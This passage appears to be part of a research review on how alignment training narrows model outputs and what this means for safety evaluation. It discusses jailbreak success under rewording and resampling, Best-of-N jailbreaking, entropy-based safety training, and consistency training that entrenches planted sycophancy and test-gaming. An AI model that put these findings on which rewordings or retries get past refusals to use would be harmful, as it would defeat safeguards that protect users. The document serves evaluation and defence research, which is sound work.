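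To see how much a request's failure probability depends on its wording, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt to get around safety training. They estimated each version's failure probability with a method that needs far fewer samples than counting failures directly. Two requests that they picked at random show how large the differences can be:

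| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

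For Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary rewording of the first request raised its failure rate from one in 5,000 to nearly one in two. The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. The smallest estimates are impossible to check by ordinary sampling, since confirming a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² would take hundreds of billions of responses.

Each of the six rewrites has a failure probability below one half. A tester who sampled the worst one once would be slightly more likely to get a safe response than a harmful one.

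In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, such as requests for ransom notes and malicious code, and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. However, at least one rewording got a partial or full answer for 27.7% of the original GPT-4o prompts and 31.8% of the original GPT-4.1 prompts.

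The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every reworded prompt had been equally likely to get through, about 67% of GPT-4o's original prompts and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have had at least one successful version. The subject mattered more than the style of rewording. For GPT-4.1, 24% of the versions that asked for ransomware text got through, compared with none of those that asked for malware code.

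Heverin also reports an entropy for each original prompt, with a median of zero for both models. This measures variation across the 25 wordings of a prompt, with one response to each, so it differs from the outcome entropy of a single prompt. A value of zero means that all 25 wordings got the same kind of response. When a wording did get through, one response can't show whether it would do so every time or only did so by chance. Some rewordings asked only for a high-level description, and a partial answer to those may be fairly harmless.

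### Jailbreak prompts sent again

*The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that standard jailbreak tests send each prompt once and judge the response once. As a result, there is little data on how often the same jailbreak prompt works when it is sent repeatedly. Studies that repeat prompts tend to report how often the verdict changes or how well the responses agree. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that these scores don't give the number of failures to expect in use.

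The most direct measurement comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version gets a harmful response. They then took versions that had worked and sent each one another 100 times. For text prompts, the average share of harmful responses was:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
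|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

At temperature 1, a jailbreak that had worked once usually failed when tried again. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever, so the outcome for each prompt was much more predictable. The jailbreaks' average success rate was about the same as at temperature 1 or slightly higher.

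The average can be 46% even if no single prompt works about 46% of the time. Suppose 1% of the random versions work 90% of the time and the rest work 1% of the time. An attacker who tries versions until one succeeds will end up with a 90% version about 48% of the time and a 1% version that happened to succeed about 52% of the time. When resampled, the versions found this way succeed 43% of the time on average, though each one's own rate is either 90% or 1%.

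Hughes and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliably harmful patterns, but another of their experiments qualifies this. When they ran the whole attack at temperature 0, its success rate on text models fell by amounts ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Claude Opus to 27.7 for Gemini Pro. Sampling at temperature 0 has almost no randomness, so nearly all the remaining successes must have come from the changes to the prompt. For Claude Opus at least, the wording seems to have mattered much more than randomness in sampling.

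Random typos are also a crude jailbreak, and a carefully written role-play prompt might work more consistently. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers some evidence from a broader set of jailbreaks. It scored ten responses to each jailbreak prompt from 0 to 1 and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Most prompts had a gap of 0, but nearly one in five had a gap of 1, the largest possible.

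The outcome was constant for most prompts, which seems to support a moderate version of the claim. But the paper's figure doesn't separate prompts that produced ten refusals from those that produced ten harmful answers, since both have a gap of zero. The gap is also a poor guide to the failure rate, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time each have a 65% chance of producing both a success and a failure in ten tries.

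### Where near-certain failure occurs

The clearest cases of consistent failure are the models with planted backdoors described earlier. Among direct requests, the best estimate comes from Larsen's data, where the model complied 20 times out of 20 for about 55 combinations, or about 1.6% of the total.

Under greedy decoding, a prompt that fails usually fails almost every time, and the prompt alone almost determines whether the model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a simple classifier to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal, based on each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

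With ordinary sampling, prompts more often fail only some of the time. Models hardly ever comply with most plainly dangerous requests, and the safer models in Angell and colleagues' tests complied with most of them less than three times in 10,000. Models tend to comply in some samples and not in others when given requests on the edge of what counts as harmful, unlucky rewordings, or jailbreaks found by random search. Well-crafted jailbreaks may work almost every time, but nobody seems to have published per-prompt success rates for enough of them to tell.

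The strong claim is therefore wrong as a general rule about failing prompts. The weaker claim, that a tester can't use low output entropy to judge whether a prompt is safe, doesn't depend on the strong one.

### The same prompts before and after tuning

Testing whether preference tuning makes failing prompts fail more reliably would require sampling the same prompts many times just before and just after that tuning. The closest comparison is in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which covers Qwen 2.5 7B as a base model and after all its later training. The paper mainly studies how attack success grows with repeated attempts. Earlier papers described this growth as a power law, and Biroli disputes that it has a fixed exponent.

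Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent each harmful request inside the model, which works like a slight, meaningless rewording. The tuned model answered 100 noisy versions of each of 400 requests, 300 times each. The base model answered a smaller set, with 40 versions of 100 requests and 20 responses to each version. Biroli then fitted a five-parameter formula to the failure rates. The fitted parameters imply the following:

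| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the median request | 49% | 1.2% |
| Range for the middle two thirds of requests | 35% to 67% | 0.2% to 7% |
| Requests that fail at least half the time | about 47% | about 2% |
| Noisy versions that cause half of a typical request's failures | 46% | 7% |

Here training made the outcome both safer and more predictable. On the median request, it cut the odds of failure by a factor of about 76, and outcome entropy fell from almost one bit to about 0.1. The odds multiplier was far below 1 on most of these requests, so this is repair as well as narrowing.

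The remaining failures were also concentrated in fewer prompts. In the base model, all the noisy versions of a typical request failed at similar rates. In the tuned model, most versions almost never failed, and a few accounted for most of the failures. Training therefore made failure depend more on the prompt and less on chance in sampling, but even the worst versions of a typical request failed only about 12% of the time.

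The absolute figures are probably much too high. In a blind check of responses from a smaller Qwen model, human reviewers agreed that a response was harmful in only 14% of the cases the main judge had flagged. Biroli also chose the amount of noise so that attacks on the tuned models would succeed a few per cent of the time, and the results might look different for real jailbreaks. The comparison also includes both supervised tuning and preference tuning, so it can't separate their effects.

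Two studies separate the training stages, but neither reports failure probabilities for individual prompts. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested three successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B on harmful requests preceded by example exchanges. After supervised tuning, adding more harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. After DPO, that effect was no longer detectable, and reinforcement learning then reduced overall compliance further. Preference tuning seems to have fixed some failures that supervised tuning left, at least on average.

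*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that three attempts at DPO failed to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, yet its own responses didn't change, even to prompts from the training data. That check used only four prompts, so it shows that preference tuning can leave failing prompts failing, but not how often this happens.

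None of these studies gives each prompt's failure probability before and after preference tuning alone. The data would not be hard to collect, since the Olmo developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage. Until someone collects it, the best evidence on whether preference tuning brings individual prompts closer to failing every time is indirect and mostly from models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

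## Whether lost diversity should count as a safety benefit

A chatbot already handles most requests well almost every time. On those requests, narrowing its outputs probably makes it safer, because a model that nearly always gives its usual answer rarely gives a bad one by chance. But when the usual answer is bad, narrowing makes that answer harder to avoid or even notice.

### Rare failures at scale

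Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, so it gives 1,000 bad responses a day. If training squares the odds of failure, as sharpening does when good and bad responses are equally varied, the chance drops to one in a trillion. The service then gives one bad response about every three years, but the whole gain comes from prompts that were already safe.

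Long tasks benefit in the same way. An AI agent that takes 500 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake, makes at least one in 39% of its runs. Squaring the odds of a mistake on each action lowers that to 0.05%.

Narrowing also weakens the simplest attack, repeating a request. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If narrowing squares the per-try probability, to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 1%.

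Real models could make this kind of gain. In Angell and colleagues' tests, many requests that got a safe response under greedy decoding still got an unsafe one at least once in 10,000 samples.

Repeatable behaviour is useful because testers see before release what users will see afterwards, and engineers can reproduce problems that users report. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes narrowing as an intended effect of alignment training, because developers want good behaviour to be reliable and bad behaviour to be rare.

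### Rewarding the most confident response

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, turned low entropy into a training goal. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), needs no human labels and no reward model. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those in which it was most certain of its own words. The reward for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens is

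$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at step $t$. This measures how certain the model was while writing one particular response, whereas output entropy covers all the responses it could have written.

The idea is based on a comparison of refusals and harmful answers across 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In all four models tested, the refusals had lower average entropy. Words that decline or mention harm had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness, such as "Sure", had the highest. If the figures are in natural-log units, Llama 3.1 8B's average entropy was equivalent to a choice among 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step of a refusal and 3.2 at each step of a harmful answer.

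Shen and colleagues trained on about 15,000 unlabelled prompts, then applied 20 published jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests. These included role-play templates, requests moved into the past tense and automated searches for text to add to the prompt. The last three columns show the share of attacks that each model resisted:

| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful answers | Before | After SIRL | After DPO |
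|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% | 96.0% |

DPO did nearly as well on safety, but it needed labelled preference pairs and made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at ordinary chat. A control experiment suggests that SIRL's gains came from rewarding low entropy. When the researchers rewarded high entropy instead, Llama 3.1 8B resisted only 72.1% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 3B only 76.3%, while random rewards changed almost nothing.

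The paper claims a defence rate above 89%, which holds for the averages but not for every test. Against a random search that adapted its attack to each model, the SIRL-trained Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89% of the time, while the Llama models resisted every time.

Some of the gain could also have come from excessive caution, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The trained models' chat responses won about half of their comparisons with the original models' responses, so the trained models clearly hadn't stopped helping. But longer training made them refuse some harmless questions, and the researchers stopped after 30 steps to limit this. A weaker KL penalty raised the defence rate to 99.7% but lowered a reasoning score by 5.6 points.

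### Why confidence usually favoured refusal

Shen and colleagues take the entropy gap as a sign that aligned models have internal safety beliefs, but the cause they give is more ordinary. Safety training repeats refusals until they become templates, which have low entropy. SIRL therefore looks like a case of the stock-refusal exception, in which sharpening repairs a prompt because refusals share a few wordings and harmful answers have many. SIRL also fits the odds multiplier $M$, since a reward that is usually higher for refusals keeps $M$ below 1.

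The gap is an average, though, and the two groups overlap. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen harmful answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen refusal only 66% to 76% of the time. In the other quarter to third of pairs, the reward would favour the harmful answer. This is only a rough guide to how often training gets the wrong signal, because these pairs mix different prompts, while SIRL compares responses to the same prompt.

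With β at 0.001, as in the main experiments, $M$ is extremely sensitive to the sign of the entropy gap. If refusals to a prompt have an entropy 0.365 lower than the harmful answers, $M$ is $e^{-365}$ at the optimum, and if the gap is reversed, it is $e^{365}$. Thirty steps of training don't come close to either extreme, and the reward itself shifts as the model changes, so the formula only indicates the direction of the change.

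If a prompt fails 90% of the time, all four samples are harmful in 66% of groups. A reward based on safety labels would provide no signal in those groups, but SIRL still ranks the four samples by confidence and reinforces the most confident harmful answer.

In these experiments, SIRL seems to have avoided this problem. On the hardest of the 20 attacks, the trained Qwen 2.5 7B resisted over 90% of the time, compared with 37% for baselines, so training probably taught it to resist many prompts on which it had been failing. The training prompts came from an ordinary safety dataset, and all four models had already been through safety training. They probably refused most of the plainly harmful requests, so that training strengthened their habit of refusing and the habit carried over to jailbreaks. A model that complied with most of its training prompts could learn to comply more often instead.

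### When the usual answer is harmful

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that rewards agreement instead of confidence. The method was designed to improve models at maths without an answer key. The model answers each prompt 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct and trains the model to give it more often. The researchers mixed jailbreak prompts in with the maths problems and measured how often five small models then gave harmful answers to similar jailbreaks.

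Across 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set, harmful answers became rarer in 13, stayed level in one and became more common in one. In three of the combinations, the model gave harmful answers more than half the time at the start:

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 88% |

The same training almost completely repaired one model, made another worse and barely changed the third. Khattar and colleagues attribute the strong pull toward refusal to the method's vote counting, which compares only the last token of each response. Refusals tend to end with the same token, so their votes are counted together, while votes for harmful answers are split among many different endings. Refusals can therefore win even when they are a minority of the responses, as in the stock-refusal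 exception. The results for the three models are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how many individual prompts switched between mostly harmful answers and mostly refusals.

The narrowing also damaged maths performance. Every model did worse on competition problems when its training included jailbreaks, and in one case Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 14% to zero. The models had started reusing stock phrases, and one often called a question a classic problem and gave the answer as 0, whether or not that was right. Training with harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, apparently because it had rewarded compliance.

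*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an exact condition for when selecting by confidence backfires. This method draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad, the selected response is bad more often than a random one, and drawing more candidates makes this worse. Suppose half of a model's responses are confident and 30% of those are bad, while only 10% of the hesitant half are bad. A random response is then bad 20% of the time, and the most confident of three is bad 27.5% of the time.

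They tested seven training methods that push a model to agree with itself, on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. They then counted how often the consistency training reduced the bad behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer |
|---|---|
| Broadly harmful answers after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Gaming a test instead of doing the task | 63% |
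| Relying on an irrelevant cue in the text | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

The models that gamed tests used many different methods, while the sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The uniform behaviour became more common, probably because any procedure that favours agreement among outputs preserves a template, whether it is a refusal or flattery.

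However, confidence doesn't explain most of these effects. In most of the tests, a response's score barely predicted whether it was bad, and training on a single unselected response often worked as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is the change in the kind of text the model trains on. Sycophancy is a partial exception. Training on a single greedy response left sycophancy about the same, while selecting by confidence raised it by 4.2 percentage points. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions built on base models but hardly changed it in versions built on ordinary instruction-tuned models.

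### Asking again

When a user gets a wrong or harmful answer, the easiest remedy is to try again. If a prompt fails with probability $p$, all $k$ tries fail with probability $p^k$. Five tries all fail only 3% of the time on a prompt that fails half the time, but 95% of the time on a prompt that fails 99% of the time. If narrowing turns the first kind of prompt into the second, trying again will rarely help.

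When outputs are less diverse, retrying is less likely to produce a different answer. This makes the model safer if it usually refuses a request for a weapon recipe, because an attacker gains less by asking again. But it also makes retrying less useful to a patient whose medical question the model usually gets wrong, and the patient may take five identical replies as confirmation.

Results on school maths problems show that retrying can become much less useful without making users worse off. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the base model got 56% of the problems right on a single attempt and the finished Think model got 93%. With 16 attempts, every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once. Retrying therefore added about 40 points for the base model and at most four for the Think model. Most users would still prefer the Think model, because it is usually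 right the first time and they don't have to pick the right answer out of 16. But retrying didn't help with the few per cent of problems that the Think model got wrong every time.

Users can also tell the model what they want instead, but narrowing may weaken this remedy. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural-value question, such as individual freedom over loyalty to the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly failed to choose the other side even when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. This problem was worse with a weaker KL penalty.

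The models mostly failed because they could no longer tell which of two answers matched the requested view, not because they refused the instruction. Some extra training on that task restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the trained default, so a strong default and responsiveness to instructions are at least partly compatible. The original training was deliberately one-sided and concerned values on which people reasonably disagree, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety training.

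### Choosing among several candidates

Many systems generate several candidate answers and use a reward model to choose one. Even a perfect reward model fails when every candidate is bad. If each candidate has a 90% chance of being bad, eight independent candidates are all bad 43% of the time. If narrowing squares the odds of failure, each candidate's chance of being bad rises to 98.8%, and all eight are bad 91% of the time. On a prompt that fails only 10% of the time, at least one of the eight is almost always good, with or without narrowing. Narrowing therefore helps mainly on prompts that selection already handles, and it makes selection fail more often on the prompts that most need it.

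Losing variety only in wording has no such effect. The chooser has fewer good answers to pick from, but it can pick a safe one just as often.

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that systems of this kind select unsafe answers more often when the candidates are alike. This held across several open models and several reward models, with both simple selection and tree search. Generating more candidates did little to help. Reward models trained for safety reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

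The experiment used adversarial prompts, not extra tuning, to make the candidates alike. The prompts also pushed the candidates toward compliance, which must account for some of the unsafe answers. Safety in these systems fell as the candidates became more alike, but the study can't show how much of that drop preference tuning alone would cause.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a model gives five different answers to the same factual question, it is probably guessing. Several methods for catching errors therefore sample multiple answers, group those with the same meaning, and treat a large number of groups as a sign of uncertainty.

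For base models, agreement among samples is a fairly reliable sign that an answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths. They call a model calibrated if, for example, its majority answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree. Base models were nearly always close to calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Many of the tuned models weren't, and they were typically overconfident.

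Their explanation is based on the training loss. A base model that is 70% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by being slightly less sure of them. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Reward-based training doesn't push the model toward calibrated probabilities in the same way, because a confident right answer earns the same reward whatever the model does on its wrong ones. In one model family, the base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated than the DPO version.

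The warning disappears when a model's sampled answers all agree. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from a tuned model to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions when grouped by shared letter pairs, and for 79% when grouped by meaning. On those questions, a detector that relies on disagreement gives every answer the same score, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

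How often this happens depends heavily on the model. On 200 of the questions, Liu found that all ten answers matched this often:

| Model | Questions with a single group of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% |

In a Mistral-based family with published training stages, the share rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4.0% after DPO. DPO had the larger effect, but the result was still far below the 40% figure. Response length may also matter. In a check on 50 questions, allowing 200 tokens instead of 40 cut the share from 32% to 8%, although a larger check at 200 tokens still found 33.5%.

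Other signals of error survive alignment training better. In the same Mistral-based family, the DPO model kept 66% of the base model's entropy per token even as its answers converged, so the entropy of a single response can still help flag wrong answers. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on school maths, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, depending on how the answers were graded. Narrowing therefore isn't the only reason that detectors fail on TruthfulQA questions, since any model can state a common misconception confidently.

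Disagreement among a model's replies might also reveal jailbreaks, if jailbreaks bring safety training into conflict with instruction-following and so make the replies inconsistent. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project that began with this hypothesis and then turned to what it called the consistency confound. One of the project's revised hypotheses was that stronger alignment makes disagreement a worse signal of jailbreaks, which would follow if a well-tuned model answers a successful jailbreak as uniformly as any other prompt.

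Developers can train for agreement between samples that tracks correctness. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards this agreement as well as correct answers. It is meant to produce a model whose samples agree when it is right and vary when it is wrong. This would keep the benefit of narrowing while still letting users treat disagreement between samples as a warning of error.

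### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and some systems use one copy to check another's work. Whether the copies fail together depends on how the failures are spread over prompts. Let $\bar p$ be the average failure probability over all prompts. If two copies answer the same random prompt, the correlation between their failures is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

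If every prompt fails 5% of the time, the failure rate has zero variance across prompts, and the failures of two copies are uncorrelated. Both copies fail on only 0.25% of prompts, so comparing their answers would catch most mistakes. If 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the correlation is 1, and comparing answers catches nothing because both copies fail on the same 5% of prompts. Training that pushes each prompt toward always or never failing moves a system from the first case toward the second, even if the average failure rate stays at 5%.

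Direct studies of failures across deployed copies seem to be lacking, but repeated sampling is a good substitute, because sending a prompt to 20 identical copies is equivalent to sampling one copy 20 times. Most of the direct requests that Larsen's models fully complied with at least once got compliance in only some of the 20 samples, so copies of those models would often have responded differently to the same request. Wrong answers can be more uniform. For example, every copy of gpt-oss-20b would be likely to fail the math problem in which two-sevenths of a juggler's golf balls are blue.

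Some tasks need copies of a model to behave differently from one another. If 100 copies each pick a file at random to inspect, they should cover many files. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested base and tuned models on such tasks and measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution. That share was already high for the base models, and tuning raised it by 15 percentage points for Llama, 26 for Mistral and 34 for Qwen. Extra pretraining on code did not cause a similar increase. A hundred copies of a tuned model might therefore all inspect the same few files and miss a problem in the rest.

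### Are reliable failures easier to fix?

Defenders of narrowing can reply that a reliable failure is at least easy to study. Ordinary jailbreak tests send each prompt only once, so *The Great Pretender* proposes counting a prompt only if every one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With $k$ at ten, a prompt that jailbreaks the model 99% of the time passes this filter 90% of the time, and one that does so 10% of the time almost never passes. The filter gives engineers a list of failures they can reproduce reliably.

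They can also tell quickly whether a fix has worked. If a prompt has failed every time, a single good response after the fix shows that something has changed. If it failed only 1% of the time before the fix, they need about 300 good responses in a row to be 95% confident that the rate has dropped.

This reply works well for ordinary mistakes that users report. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker can reproduce a reliable failure as easily as an engineer can, and developers may have to search a great many prompts to find it. A reproducible failure can still be hard to train away, and a fix may not work on a reworded version of the prompt.

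Less varied outputs therefore make known failures easier to work on, and I expect this to help most when a company has good reporting and few determined attackers.

### Mostly safe, borderline and failing prompts

The effect of narrowing on safety depends on how often the prompt failed before and on which kind of answer is more stereotyped. The table applies the rule for squaring response probabilities to three prompts:

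| Failure before | Good and bad equally varied | Good answers ten times less varied | Bad answers ten times less varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (mostly safe) | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 50% (borderline) | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 95% (failing) | 99.7% | 97.3% | 99.97% |

The mostly safe prompt becomes safer in every column. The failing prompt gets worse in every column, even when harmful answers are ten times as varied as refusals. Sharpening would bring its rate of harmful answers below one half only if those answers were more than 361 times as varied as the good ones. The borderline prompt can get better or worse. A reward that favours good answers would improve all three prompts, but it would do so by favouring those answers, which could happen without any narrowing.

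For prompts that a model usually answers safely, lower output diversity should count as a safety benefit if the probability of failure has fallen in tests large enough to detect rare failures. Those tests should include harmless requests, because a model can reduce its rare failures by refusing more requests of every kind.

For prompts that succeeded about half the time before alignment training, evaluations should count how many now succeed more often and how many fail more often, because the average success rate can hide large changes in both directions. Users who now get a good answer gain a lot, but the others lose the roughly even chance of success they had on each new try.

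Developers should assume that lost diversity has no safety benefit on failing prompts until repeated samples of the same prompt show a lower failure probability. They should also measure the share of prompts on which all samples are bad, using eight samples per prompt, for example, because retries, voting and selection can't fix those failures. If that share rises while the average failure rate falls, the model has become safer for most users, but the remaining failures are harder to fix by resampling.

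## How to test a model whose failures depend on the prompt

If a model responds to a prompt in nearly the same way every time, a tester who can run a fixed number of tests learns more from new prompts than from repeats. Some questions still require repeats, and testers can use statistical methods for failures too rare to find by chance. Each method handles a particular kind of rarity, and all of them work poorly when users send prompts unlike the ones in the test.

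### New prompts or more samples

Suppose a tester draws $m$ prompts at random from a large pool and samples each one $k$ times. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the failure probability $p$ across prompts. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is the randomness that remains once the prompt is fixed. More samples per prompt shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term.

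*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If training pushed the probabilities toward 0 and 1 until $V_{\text{between}}$ was 5/24 and $V_{\text{within}}$ was 1/24, with the same average, unlimited repeats would cut the variance by only a sixth.

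Those repeats are extra calls. If the total number of calls is fixed, every repeat also costs the tester a new prompt. Take the scattered and concentrated models from earlier, which both fail on 0.1% of requests, and a budget of 1,000 calls:

| Test | Chance of catching the scattered model | Chance of catching the concentrated model | Standard error for the concentrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 63% | 63% | 0.1 points |
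| 100 prompts, ten times each | 63% | 9.5% | 0.3 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 63% | 1.0% | 1.0 point |

For the scattered model, it doesn't matter how the tester divides the calls among prompts, because every call is equally likely to fail. For the concentrated model, only the number of different prompts matters. A tester who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing therefore loses nothing by using 1,000 different prompts, at least for this purpose.

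If 1,000 different prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.3%, for any model. If 100 prompts produce no failures in ten samples each, the bound that holds for any model is only 3%. Treating those 1,000 responses as independent would wrongly give a bound of 0.3%, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns against pooling repeated answers this way.

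New prompts aren't always free. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as $c$ samples, the best number of samples per prompt is

$$k = \sqrt{c\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

At $c = 20$, this gives about six samples per prompt in the evenly spread case and two in the narrowed one. The formula also assumes that the prompts represent a larger pool. If a developer cares only about a fixed list of, for example, 300 dangerous requests, the variance between prompts adds no uncertainty, and sampling each prompt more times is the only way to learn more.

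### What repeats are good for

Sampling a prompt repeatedly shows how the model tends to respond to it. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared small samples with the majority label over 20 responses. A single response agreed with the majority on 92.5% of prompts, so testing each prompt once would mislabel about one in 13. Three samples were enough for 95% agreement and ten for more than 97%. But a prompt that fails 5% of the time still has "refusal" as its majority label, so agreement with the majority is a poor guide to rare failures.

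Repeats at temperature 0 are much less informative. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used such repeats, with three samples per prompt, to imitate common benchmark practice. For several models, a large majority of prompts showed no failures. The three responses are nearly identical, so the test has little chance of catching a failure that appears only under ordinary sampling.

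A sensible compromise is to sample many prompts once and repeat only the ones that fail. Sampling 900 prompts once and holding back 100 calls lowers the chance of catching either model only from 63% to 59%, and the tester can use the held-back calls to check whether a failure was a fluke. The estimate of that prompt's failure rate should exclude the original failure, because the prompt was chosen for having failed.

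Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, turn this idea into a procedure. They keep a probability distribution over each prompt's failure rate and update it after every sample. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, a prompt that has failed $f$ times in $n$ samples has the distribution

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+f,\; 1+n-f)$$

If we assume before testing that every failure rate is equally likely, one failure in one sample gives a 75% probability that the prompt fails at least half the time. Five failures in five samples raise that probability to 98%. The starting assumption matters a lot with so few samples, and it is too pessimistic for a model that almost never fails.

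A tester can combine the distributions for single prompts into any summary, such as the number of prompts above a threshold or the rate of the worst prompt. In one test, GPT-4o mini refused most of 100 harmful requests more than 95% of the time. Yet Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. An attacker using such a request would almost always succeed on the first try, but the request would have little effect on the average over all 100.

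Averages hid differences in harmless tasks too. Two OpenAI models each reliably beat the other on a different set of 20-odd chat questions, even though a judge preferred each model about half the time overall. On 27 web-research questions, an agent got 17 right in a single run, but its success rate was probably above 90% on only about six.

Their procedure takes each new sample from the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts are above the threshold. This saved more than 40% of the samples on three of the four benchmarks, but almost none on the harmful requests when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. It saved so little there because, under the same starting assumption, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, so the samples are used on prompts that were never in doubt. For a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals are enough,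 and with thresholds of 80% or lower, the procedure saved 54% to 84% of the samples on these requests.

### Reweighting prompts

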